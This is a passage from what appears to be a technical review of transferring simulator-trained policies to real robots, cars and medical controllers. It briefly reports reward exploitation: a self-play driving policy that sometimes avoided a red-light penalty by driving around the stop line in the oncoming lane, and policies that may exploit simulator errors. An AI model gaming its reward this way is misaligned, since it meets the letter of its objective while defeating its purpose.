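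Skills that involve contact can still transfer zero-shot. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a policy with force feedback that was trained only to insert a hexagonal part in simulation. It succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that it had not trained on. Force feedback probably helps because the robot can detect that a part has caught on the rim and shift it, even if the simulated friction was slightly wrong. A tight fit doesn't always prevent transfer either. An earlier insertion method, in *Integrating Model-based Control and RL for Sim2Real Transfer of Tight Insertion Policies* (2025), became less reliable on a rectangular part with a tolerance of 0.1 mm, but *InsertAnything* reports insertions with a clearance as small as 0.02 mm.

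Walking can also fail to transfer. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) shows simulator-trained policies for a four-legged robot failing on a slippery slope and on foam, where the robot's feet can slide or sink.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

The most direct way to narrow the gap is system identification. An engineer sends commands to the real robot, records what happens, runs the same commands in the simulator, and adjusts the simulator's settings until the two results agree. If $x_i$ is a sequence of commands, $o_i$ the recording, $S_\theta(x_i)$ the simulated result under settings $\theta$, and $\ell$ a measure of the difference, the chosen settings are

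$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i \ell\big(S_\theta(x_i),\,o_i\big).$$

Matching a simulator to recordings works only if different settings would produce different recordings. A video of a puck sliding to a stop reveals its coefficient of friction but not its mass, because a heavy puck and a light one with the same coefficient slow down at the same rate. But how the puck moves when a robot pushes it depends on both. The engineer can solve this with another measurement, such as weighing the puck.

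Measurements can't solve the problem if the simulator's equations have the wrong form. As a simplified example, suppose that dry friction holds a real nail, resisting with the same force at any speed. The simulator instead makes resistance proportional to speed, as if the nail were moving through thick oil. A simulated blow with half the momentum then drives the nail half as far, but a real one drives it only a quarter as far. If the engineer measures 4 mm for a full blow and 1 mm for a half-strength blow, the least-squares fit gives a simulated depth of 3.6 mm times the strength of the blow:

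| Strength of blow | Real depth (mm) | Depth in the fitted simulator (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 3.6 |
| Half | 1 | 1.8 |
| Quarter | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Suppose the robot has to sink the nail 12 mm in at most eight blows. Eight half-strength blows sink it 14.4 mm in the simulator but only 8 mm in reality. If harder swings miss more often, training will favour gentler ones, and the policy will fail on the real nail. No other setting would fix the simulator, because every setting gives a straight line and the real relationship is curved.

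Yin and colleagues argue that simulations of hammering have this kind of error, and that no choice of settings would make them accurate. They tested two methods that fit a simulator's settings to a small amount of real data, and both did poorly. This supports their argument but doesn't prove it, because a fit can also fail when there is too little data or the search for settings is poor.

### Training across many settings

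Domain randomisation avoids having to find the right settings. The designer chooses a range for each one, such as a hammer mass between 15 and 150 grams. Before each simulated run, the program draws a new set of values at random, and the learning algorithm updates the policy on the results. If $p(\theta)$ is the distribution of settings and $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with settings $\theta$, training looks for the policy that solves

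$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

Researchers hope that a policy that copes with the whole range of simulated conditions will also cope with the real system. A wider range is more likely to include something close to reality, but it can also make the policy too cautious. Suppose a robot has to push a puck to the edge of a table without pushing it off, and half of the simulated tables are slippery. A firm push earns 10 points on a rough table and loses 20 on a slippery one, an average of −5. A gentle push earns 4 on either. Training therefore settles on the gentle push, which earns 6 points less than the firm push if the real table is rough.

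The designer can also make the policy too risky. If only 10% of the simulated tables are slippery, the firm push has the best average, 7, so the robot learns to use it and will push the puck off a slippery real table. Training maximizes the average over the chosen distribution, which doesn't guarantee a good result on any particular table.

A policy with memory can avoid some of this trade-off. It can give the puck a small push, observe how far it slides, and then decide how hard to push next. But the real system still has to resemble something in the training range. In the nail example, the designer could vary the resistance tenfold, and every simulated nail would still move in proportion to the blow. Yin and colleagues varied the nail's damping tenfold, and also varied its size, its position and the hammer's mass. Policies trained on randomised simulations did poorly on all five of their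 tasks, including policies that used a history of past observations.

### Learning a correction to the simulator

If no setting fits, an engineer can keep the simulator and train a model to predict its remaining error. This method, called residual learning, uses records of real states, actions and next states. For each record, the engineer subtracts the simulator's prediction from what really happened, then trains a model $\delta$ on the differences. The corrected prediction is

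$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\delta(s_t,a_t),$$

where *f* is the original simulator. Policy training then continues in the corrected version. The correction can represent effects that the original equations leave out, and it usually needs less data than a model learned from scratch, because the simulator already accounts for much of the motion.

The correction is reliable only near the data it was fitted to. In the nail example, the simulator needs a correction of +0.4 mm for a full blow and −0.8 mm for a half-strength one. A straight line fits both points exactly, but it gives a correction of −1.4 mm for a quarter-strength blow, so the corrected simulator predicts that hitting the nail will pull it 0.5 mm out of the board. A more sensible model could avoid that result, but it would still be extrapolating to blows that nobody had recorded, and training might steer the policy towards those blows.

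The method also requires good measurements of the real state. Levy and colleagues note that many corrected simulators require estimates of where objects are or when they touch. These estimates are hard to make when, for example, a robot's hand blocks the camera's view of the part it is holding.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which can come from both the simulator and the real robot. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine the two in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*. Guided by two cameras, their robot arm used a cylindrical rod to push a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. A person controlling the arm remotely provided the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones.

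The researchers trained a Diffusion Policy, a neural network that starts with random actions and removes noise step by step until the actions resemble those in the demonstrations. If $L_{\text{real}}$ and $L_{\text{sim}}$ are its average errors on the two kinds of data, training minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{sim}}.$$

The mixing ratio $\alpha$ is the share of training examples drawn from real data. With 10 real demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones, merging the two sets gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.5%. At an $\alpha$ of 25%, training uses each real demonstration about 67 times as often as each simulated one.

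They tried 10, 50 and 150 real demonstrations, combined with either 500 or 2,000 simulated ones and several mixing ratios. The table gives the number of successes in 20 real trials:

| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 | No improvement possible |

With 150 real demonstrations, adding simulated data slightly reduced performance, but the drop could be due to chance. The best results for the smaller sets of real demonstrations are probably a little too high, because Wei and colleagues picked the best of several mixing ratios after testing them all. The benefit doesn't depend on that choice, because with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every ratio they tried beat real data alone.

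Increasing the number of simulated demonstrations from 500 to 2,000 either improved performance or left it unchanged, and made the mixing ratio less important. Wei and colleagues then replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics, lighting and demonstrations, so they could test each policy 200 times and use up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. Performance rose with the amount of data from the first simulator, then levelled off. It levelled off higher when there were more demonstrations from the second simulator, which stood in for reality. They concluded that simulated data can't replace real data, although the evidence for the plateau comes from two simulators and a single task.

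In one experiment, policies did worse when the simulated images looked exactly like the target environment than when there was a visible difference. The two environments had different physics and so required different actions, and a policy that couldn't tell them apart could use the wrong ones. Giving the policy an explicit label for the environment improved performance. Better simulated physics also seemed to matter more than better images. So copying the look of the real world is not always worth the effort, at least if the physics is still wrong.

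Wei and colleagues also found that training on simulated demonstrations first and real ones afterwards worked less well than mixing them from the start. But both procedures use a fixed set of demonstrations, whereas a robot that practises can collect data on its own mistakes.

### Practising on the real robot

Fine-tuning continues training a policy on the real robot after it has been trained in simulation. Running the same reinforcement learning algorithm on real data is the obvious way to do this, but it often makes the policy much worse at first, because the early updates overwrite useful behaviour before the robot has gathered enough experience to replace it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

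Yin and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the value function from simulation. This function, $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$, estimates how much reward the simulator-trained policy would go on to earn from state *s*. During practice, the robot learns to maximise the reward over the next *H* real steps plus the simulated value of the state it reaches:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}g^t r(s_t)+g^H V_{\text{sim}}(s_H)\right].$$

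The value function already includes the information that raising the hammer helps drive in the nail, so the robot doesn't have to discover this through practice. It only has to learn which commands produce the right movements on the real arm. One version of the method uses a single step and another uses four.

For this to work, the robot must be able to make progress, as the simulator measures it, from every state. Formally, there must always be an action for which

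$$\mathbb E[g V_{\text{sim}}(s')]\ge V_{\text{sim}}(s)-r(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state in the real system. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum whose real motion includes friction that the simulator omits. The simulated commands would move the real pendulum incorrectly, but a motor can apply extra torque to cancel the friction, and the pendulum then moves as it did in simulation. If the motor is too weak to do so, the condition may fail.

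When the condition holds, errors in the value function cause much less loss. If $V_{\text{sim}}$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, an earlier theorem limits the loss to roughly $\epsilon g^H/(1-g^H)$, while Yin and colleagues obtain roughly $\epsilon g^H$. With $g = 0.99$ and $H = 1$, the limit falls from $99\epsilon$ to $0.99\epsilon$. Both formulas omit constant factors and a further term for errors in any learned model of the real system. Yin and colleagues' limit applies only when $H$ is small enough.

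The robot began with 20 real practice runs, then alternated between practice and training. It reached a 100% success rate on hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% on inserting the table leg within two hours. Other fine-tuning methods improved more slowly, and some failed entirely. Yin and colleagues found no benefit from adding simulated data during practice, whereas Wei and colleagues got their best results from mixing simulated and real data. An important difference is that Wei and colleagues' method imitates fixed demonstrations, while Yin and colleagues' method learns from the robot's own attempts.

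An hour is not much practice, but it requires a setting where failure does little harm, as when the robot misses a nail. The researchers kept the arm inside a restricted space for safety. They also had to track the objects by colour or with printed markers so the computer could calculate rewards, and tuning every method for real-world performance took them a long time.

### Learning from simulated failures

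A robot can also use a simulator to learn what failure looks like. In work presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Levy and colleagues trained a world model on simulated mistakes and recoveries. To plan each step, the robot generates many possible action sequences, uses the model to predict the total reward of each, and chooses an action by combining the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards.

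Such a planner needs to know what happens after bad actions as well as good ones. If the model has seen only successful insertions, it may predict that a careless movement will also succeed, and the planner may choose that movement. Real failures are expensive to collect, so Levy and colleagues created them in simulation by:

1. training an expert policy with access to the exact positions of objects, and saving weaker versions along the way,
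2. running simulations that switched between the expert and the weaker versions, with short bursts of random actions, and
3. training the world model on the resulting camera images, actions and rewards, along with the expert's estimates of future reward.

The world model has separate parts for interpreting images, predicting the next state, and estimating rewards and values. On the real robot, the researchers retrained only the part that predicts the next state. Their reasoning resembles that of Yin and colleagues. A peg close to its hole is better than one far away whatever the friction, so the estimates of reward and value need only put real states in the right order. But the effect of a push depends on friction, and the robot can learn that effect just by comparing its predictions with what its cameras and sensors record.

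The method still needed 15 to 30 minutes of real data, but with that it improved performance on all four real tasks: inserting a peg, inserting a table leg, walking on a slippery slope, and walking on foam. On the slope, the original model predicted firm footing where the robot's feet slipped, and the retrained model predicted the slip. Other fine-tuning methods improved performance little or made it worse.

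Because the value estimates stay fixed, an error in them can persist however much the robot practises. Suppose a real peg goes in only if the robot first backs it out and turns it, but in the simulator pushing is always better. The value function would then rate backing out as worse than pushing, and a planner that looks only a short way ahead might never try it. Better predictions of the next state wouldn't fix this.

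### When the robot changes too

The methods so far adapt a simulator or policy to a particular robot. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the robot itself kept changing. Four AI coding agents designed robots from toy-brick parts, motors and a custom 3D-printed part. Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap or a rope, at one of three levels of difficulty. The agents also programmed the motors with a fixed timetable of speeds. The robots couldn't sense anything, so they couldn't correct errors during a run.

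The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 total tries. Tyres gripped less than expected, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears slipped out of place.

One of the coding agents then revised the simulator. It requested simple bench tests, which showed, for example, that a friction pin could hold only 4.5 newton-millimetres instead of the assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of real runs with simulated ones and added missing effects, such as joints that come apart under load. The agent went beyond ordinary system identification by changing the simulator's equations as well as its settings. The revised simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 recorded runs, including 9 of the 10 that the agent had set aside for validation.

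All four agents then designed new robots in the revised simulator, and the researchers built every design that passed. Of these, 66% crossed the real course. The figure was 77% at the easiest level, 68% at the middle level and 42% at the hardest. These percentages are somewhat generous because a design counted as a success if it crossed in any of up to three tries. They also cover only some of the 135 robots the researchers built by hand over the whole project, work that took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and testing.

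The drop from 9 correct predictions in 10 to a 66% success rate may be partly because the agents changed the new designs repeatedly until they passed in simulation, which could have favored designs that relied on the simulator's remaining errors. The validation runs used robots designed before the revision, so those robots weren't selected this way. The two figures also measure different things, because correctly predicting a failure counts toward the first but not the second.

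For each of the 18 designs that failed at the two easier levels, the researchers gave the video back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the original design then failed in simulation as it had in the video. The redesigned robot had to pass at least three of five simulations that varied motor strength, timing and other uncertain settings, a small-scale use of domain randomisation. One robot's spoked wheels had spun uselessly against a ridge. Its agent lowered the simulated friction between the plastic and the ridge from 0.39 to 0.30, then replaced the wheels with slower, stronger ones that had legs instead of rims.

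One round of redesign cut failures from 18 to 5 and raised the success rate at these two levels from 73% to 93%. But the agents were correcting a known failure on the same course, so 93% is not an estimate of how often a new design would work the first time. Nehme and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to redesign after watching the videos, and they did not measure how much the simulator changes contributed. Each simulator change was fitted to a single failure and not checked against the other recorded runs. The researchers leave building one simulator that accounts for all the failures to future work.

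## What has simulation been allowed to replace in driving and medicine?

Developers of driving and medical systems use simulators for experiments that would be too dangerous to run on people, such as letting a car learn about pedestrians by trial and error, or withholding insulin from a child to test a new controller. Companies and regulators have accepted some of the simulated results in place of real tests. Which results they accepted depended largely on how well the simulator could predict the response of another driver, or of a patient's body, to an action nobody had taken.

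### Replaying a near-miss

When a company tests an automated car with a trained operator in the driving seat, the operator sometimes takes over to prevent a possible crash. This protects people nearby, but it also removes the evidence the company wants, which is what the car would have done if left alone. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, estimates the missing outcome:

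1. The simulator gives the car the position, speed and acceleration it had just before the operator took over.
2. The driving software that was running at the time receives the recorded sensor data, and the simulator computes where the car would have gone in the next few seconds.
3. A check looks for any overlap between this simulated path and the recorded paths of other road users.
4. If there is an overlap, a model of human reactions replaces the other road user's recorded path, and the check runs again.

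The last step matters because the recorded road users were responding to the operator's driving. Schwall and colleagues give the example of an automated car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind doesn't brake. If the simulator slows the automated car but replays the recorded path of the car behind, it may show a collision that a real driver would have prevented.

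Suppose that both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and that the software would have slowed to 6 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay of *τ* seconds, the gap shrinks by 9*τ* metres in total. The result then depends on the delay:

| Assumed behaviour of the driver behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Follows the recorded path without braking | Collision after about 3.2 seconds |
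| Brakes after 1 second | 6 metres to spare |
| Brakes after 1.5 seconds | 1.5 metres to spare |
| Brakes after 2 seconds | Collision |

Waymo fitted its reaction models to records of real collisions and near-collisions. In these models, people react when events differ from what they expected, within limits on how hard they brake and steer. The published results use a single reaction for each situation. Schwall and colleagues note that using a range of reactions is possible but more complicated. In the example, if one driver in five takes 2 seconds to brake, a model with a fixed delay of 1.5 seconds counts no collisions, although the expected number is 0.2.

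The results cover 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020. More than 99.9% of the operators' takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, and another 18 contacts really happened. Of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag inflated or would have, five were simulated, so a count of real contacts alone would have missed them.

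The real and simulated contacts also differed in kind. In 14 of the 18 real ones, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, but only 2 of the 29 simulated ones were rear-end collisions. An operator can brake for a car that turns across the road but can do little about one approaching from behind, which probably explains much of the difference. The reaction models may also make following drivers more reliable than they are, so the simulation would miss some rear-end collisions. The totals don't show how much each explanation contributes.

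In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says that neither simulation nor real driving alone provides enough information to decide that a car is ready for release. Simulation replaced the dangerous encounters, but Waymo still needed real driving to find out which ones to simulate. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 test scenarios, which Waymo checked against events from supervised driving on public roads.

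### Putting the software into fatal crashes

Near-misses provide little information about deaths. Waymo's 6.1 million miles included no collision with even a 10% risk of serious injury, and it could take more than 10 billion miles to prove an effect on deaths from road driving alone. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) therefore started from 107 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that the work was for Waymo. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software in simulation.

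The study left out motorcycles, heavy vehicles, vehicles with trailers, and roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, among other cases. This left 72 crashes, with 91 drivers to replace. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action started the sequence, in 52 cases and the responder in 39.

Simply replacing the original driver with the software would avoid many crashes just by changing when the vehicle arrives. For example, if the original driver was speeding and the software keeps to the limit, it reaches the junction after the other vehicle has gone. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They started the software far enough away that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, then let it drive normally.

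The other vehicle never reacted, even if its driver had braked in the real crash. This is the opposite of the assumption in Waymo's near-miss replays. Real drivers often brake before a crash, so leaving out that braking generally makes the test harder for the software. The researchers also ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

The software avoided every crash when it replaced the initiator. When it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made four more less severe, with impact speeds 19% to 66% lower than the human driver's. The other three, in which another vehicle struck the car from behind, were unchanged.

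The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic. Software that follows the rules of the road avoids most of these actions without any emergency manoeuvre. These actions led to deaths, so avoiding them is still a real benefit if the software behaves the same way on the road.

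A larger problem is that the sample contains only situations in which human driving ended in a death. Suppose human drivers would avoid a crash in 999 of 1,000 dangerous situations, and the software in 995. The software is worse, with five crashes instead of one. But if it succeeds in the one situation where the human drivers failed, it will get a perfect score in a study of past human crashes. Scanlon and colleagues warn that the crashes they studied may not represent those an automated car would have, and that their results aren't a full estimate of its effect on safety.

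The earlier study also compared the software only with the people who had crashed. A later Waymo study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, put a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver into reconstructed crashes from the same set, leaving out those where a vehicle struck another from behind. The model approaches each conflict exactly as the software does, so the comparison measures only how well each performs the emergency manoeuvre. This is a fairer standard, but it again requires an assumption about how a person reacts.

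### Fixed traffic, rules and self-play

A replay of a near-miss lasts a few seconds, but a driving policy in training may spend much longer away from the recorded path. The recorded traffic doesn't react to the policy, so it becomes less realistic the further the policy departs from what the human driver did. For example, a car that enters the recording after ten seconds may appear on top of the car the policy is driving.

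*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a partial remedy. Its simulator releases a late arrival only if the policy's car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of the recorded position and direction, and the arrival wouldn't cause an immediate collision. This prevents absurd crashes, but a policy that drives differently from the human meets less of the recorded traffic.

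Simulated vehicles can instead follow a rule. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common choice since 2000, sets a vehicle's acceleration to

$$a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],$$

where *a* is its maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would like, and *s* the distance to the vehicle ahead. The desired distance $s^*$ grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. A vehicle that follows this rule will brake behind one that slows down, but the formula has no term for hesitating at a junction, letting somebody in or moving aside.

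In self-play, the policy in training also controls the other road users. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The researchers gave each road user a random destination and random weights on goals such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. No road user could see another's weights, so the policy had to learn to cope with unpredictable behaviour. Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, and used no human driving data.

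The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, without further training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined its collisions on two of them. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians on fixed paths who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attributed about 104 to rule-based vehicles that, for example, swerved into the car, and about 78 to scenarios that began with a collision. They considered only five avoidable. They were judging their own policy, although they published videos of the collisions. If they are right, these two benchmarks can no longer distinguish between very good policies, because most of the remaining errors are in the simulated traffic.

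The policy also averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in GIGAFLOW itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, a rate of about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers. The two figures aren't comparable, because every other driver in the simulated test was a copy of the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety, and the policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of detecting them with cameras. The researchers say such policies need techniques for transfer to reality before anyone can claim they work on physical roads.

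Copies of one policy can also develop habits that people don't share. For instance, the copies may all learn that the faster car goes first when two cars meet at a narrow gap. This avoids collisions between copies, but a human driver who expects the car nearer the gap to go first may collide with one. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Its method rewards the policy for behaviour to which a model trained on human driving assigns high probability.

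Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the policy. On the standard test routes of CARLA, a driving simulator, their best model scored 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the GIGAFLOW policy. Their models were about a tenth of the size and had much less simulated experience, so the comparison doesn't show that self-play is unreliable in general. The failures do show that performance depends heavily on details of the simulator.

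The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction, with a penalty for crossing it. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, the simulator used for testing, defined a violation differently. Policies trained without small random changes in the strength of steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where a car responds less directly to commands. These results only cover a move from one simulator to another, and a real car would add further differences.

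*DriveZero* used rule-following vehicles for its main training results but self-play for the version intended for real roads, because real drivers respond to a car in ways that rules and recordings don't capture. Self-play made little difference to its nuPlan score. The paper attributes this to nuPlan's traffic following the Intelligent Driver Model, which means the benchmark doesn't reward a policy for handling more natural behaviour. If so, a developer who chose between the two versions by nuPlan score could easily pick the one less suited to real roads.

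The same caution applies to claims that a policy drives better than humans. *DriveZero* reports a higher average nuPlan score than a replay of the human drivers' recorded paths. In the tests with reactive traffic, other vehicles behave differently than they did in the recording, and the replay can't adjust to them. A policy that can adjust has an advantage in those tests even if it doesn't drive better than the human did.

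### Training in generated video

Newer simulators generate what the car's cameras would see, so developers can train the whole system, from images to steering. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a model that produces video for seven cameras at once. Its inputs include the car's movements, the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions of other road users. XPeng uses the previous version for testing and reinforcement learning.

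Such a model is limited in what it can learn because no footage exists of journeys the car didn't make. XPeng built about a million training examples by reconstructing recorded places in three dimensions and rendering the background from alternative routes. The model still had to reproduce the recorded video, with the car's original movements. This teaches it to draw a known street from a new angle, but gives it no examples of what other drivers would have done if the car had moved differently.

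The report also states that developers must specify the paths of other road users separately. The model can convincingly show a van braking, but it doesn't determine whether the van brakes. More realistic video therefore helps reduce the difference between simulated and real camera images, but doesn't make the simulated reactions of other drivers more realistic.

There is little evidence from real roads. *X-World 1.6* reports that testers noticed qualitative improvements in driving, but it gives no quantitative road results. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in a learned simulator improved a policy's safety and compliance with traffic rules, but it also compared driving behaviour in simulation. If the same model was used for both training and testing, some of the improvement could come from the policy exploiting the model's errors.

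*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) concludes that zero-shot transfer to full-size vehicles "remains very limited". It gives two technical reasons. Many policies rely on inputs that only a simulator can provide, such as a perfect overhead map of nearby traffic, and they learn steering and braking commands that fit the simulated car. *DriveZero* avoids the need for simulator-only inputs on the road by using its simulator-trained policy to teach a second network, which learns to produce the same paths from camera images alone. Only the second network drives the car.

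### What the approval rules require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It also needs a safety management system that is subject to audit and covers the driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026).

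The rules allow simulation as part of the evidence only if virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft also applied the credibility requirement to track and road tests. This is sensible because track tests can involve simulation too, such as using an inflatable pedestrian in place of a real one.

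Physical testing remains compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing, and monitoring after release. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained, in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods. Because the rules aren't mainly a fixed list of manoeuvres with pass marks, a manufacturer has considerable freedom in deciding what each kind of test should show.

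This makes the judgement of credibility very important, and some of the detail was still unsettled after the vote. A separate guidance document covers simulation credibility and the confirmatory tests used to check a manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as due for restructuring and refinement before a session in September 2026. The European Commission took a similar approach in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. They accept virtual tests alongside physical ones if the manufacturer demonstrates that its simulation tools are credible.

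### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and have to take more. An automatic controller, often called an artificial pancreas, reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over time, and too much can cause dangerously low glucose within hours. Testing a new controller on people is therefore risky.

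In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how it represents the movement of glucose through the stomach, gut and blood, and the action of insulin. In general form, it computes

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,m_t,u_t;\theta_i),$$

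where $x_t$ is the state of the patient's body, $m_t$ is food, $u_t$ is insulin, and $\theta_i$ is a set of values, such as sensitivity to insulin, that belongs to virtual patient *i*. The simulator adds realistic errors to the glucose reading, the controller chooses a dose from that reading, and an imperfect simulated pump delivers it.

The developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing these values from distributions based on real people with diabetes. The approach resembles domain randomisation in robotics, but here its purpose is to expose a fragile controller before anyone is hurt. Simulating a full day takes under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

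The simulator can estimate the effect of a dose that no doctor would give. It can do this because its equations describe how glucose and insulin interact, and researchers can measure much of that interaction in experiments. Exogenous inputs such as meals are also fairly simple to handle because the controller's doses don't usually change them, although low blood glucose might lead someone to eat a snack. Frequent sensor readings also help because they let the controller correct small errors before they grow.

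Even so, the accepted version had important gaps. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a review, the 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning. The same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner.

Suppose a patient needs 7.5 units of insulin for a meal at breakfast but only 5 for the same meal at dinner. In a simulator that uses one average insulin sensitivity, the meal might require 6 units at both times. A controller tuned to that simulator would give too little insulin in the morning and too much in the evening, when the patient may be about to sleep. A version released in 2017 added the changes in sensitivity over the day, and its simulated days closely matched readings from real sensors.

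Developers also had to extend the simulator for new treatments. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes adding a long-acting insulin using data from people who had taken repeated doses of it. It describes the FDA's acceptance as covering preclinical trials of "certain insulin treatments", which is much narrower than general permission to replace experiments.

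Human trials remained necessary. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and limits the simulator's role to testing stability and extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. A later six-month randomised trial, reported by Brown and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, estimated the benefit of a controller whose algorithm originated at the University of Virginia. The 168 participants were all at least 14 years old. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The trial supports the whole process of developing the controller in simulation and then testing it in people, but it doesn't show how accurately the simulator had predicted the gain.

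Researchers now also use the simulator to develop controllers by reinforcement learning. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* reports tests of one such controller on 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated children in an open-source version of the simulator, and describes this as a step before research on people. The FDA accepted the simulator for checking controllers, but using it to train them needs separate evidence, because a learning algorithm may exploit the ways the simulated body is simpler than a real one. A dose limit, like the one in that controller, can reduce this danger.

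### Learning sepsis treatment from records

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and often disagree about the doses. Hospitals have detailed records of these decisions, so several groups have trained treatment policies on them. Komorowski and colleagues described the best-known of these policies, the AI Clinician, in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They estimated that its choices of fluids and blood-pressure drugs were better on average than doctors' choices, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

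*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* provides the same kind of evidence for a different sepsis treatment, and a favourable estimate from off-policy evaluation. As with the kidney-stone procedures, the patients who received the preferred treatment may have been less ill to begin with.

As an illustration, take 800 patients with mild sepsis and 200 with severe sepsis. The mild cases have a 5% risk of death at either of two doses. The severe cases have a 60% risk at the low dose and 50% at the high dose. Doctors can see who looks severely ill, but the record doesn't show it. They give the low dose to 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones:

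| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the low dose | 740 | 48 | 6.5% |
| Received the high dose | 260 | 94 | 36.2% |

A policy that recommends the low dose for everyone would raise the number of deaths from 142 to 160, because the severe cases would lose the benefit of the high dose. It would still look excellent, since mortality is far lower among patients who received the low dose.

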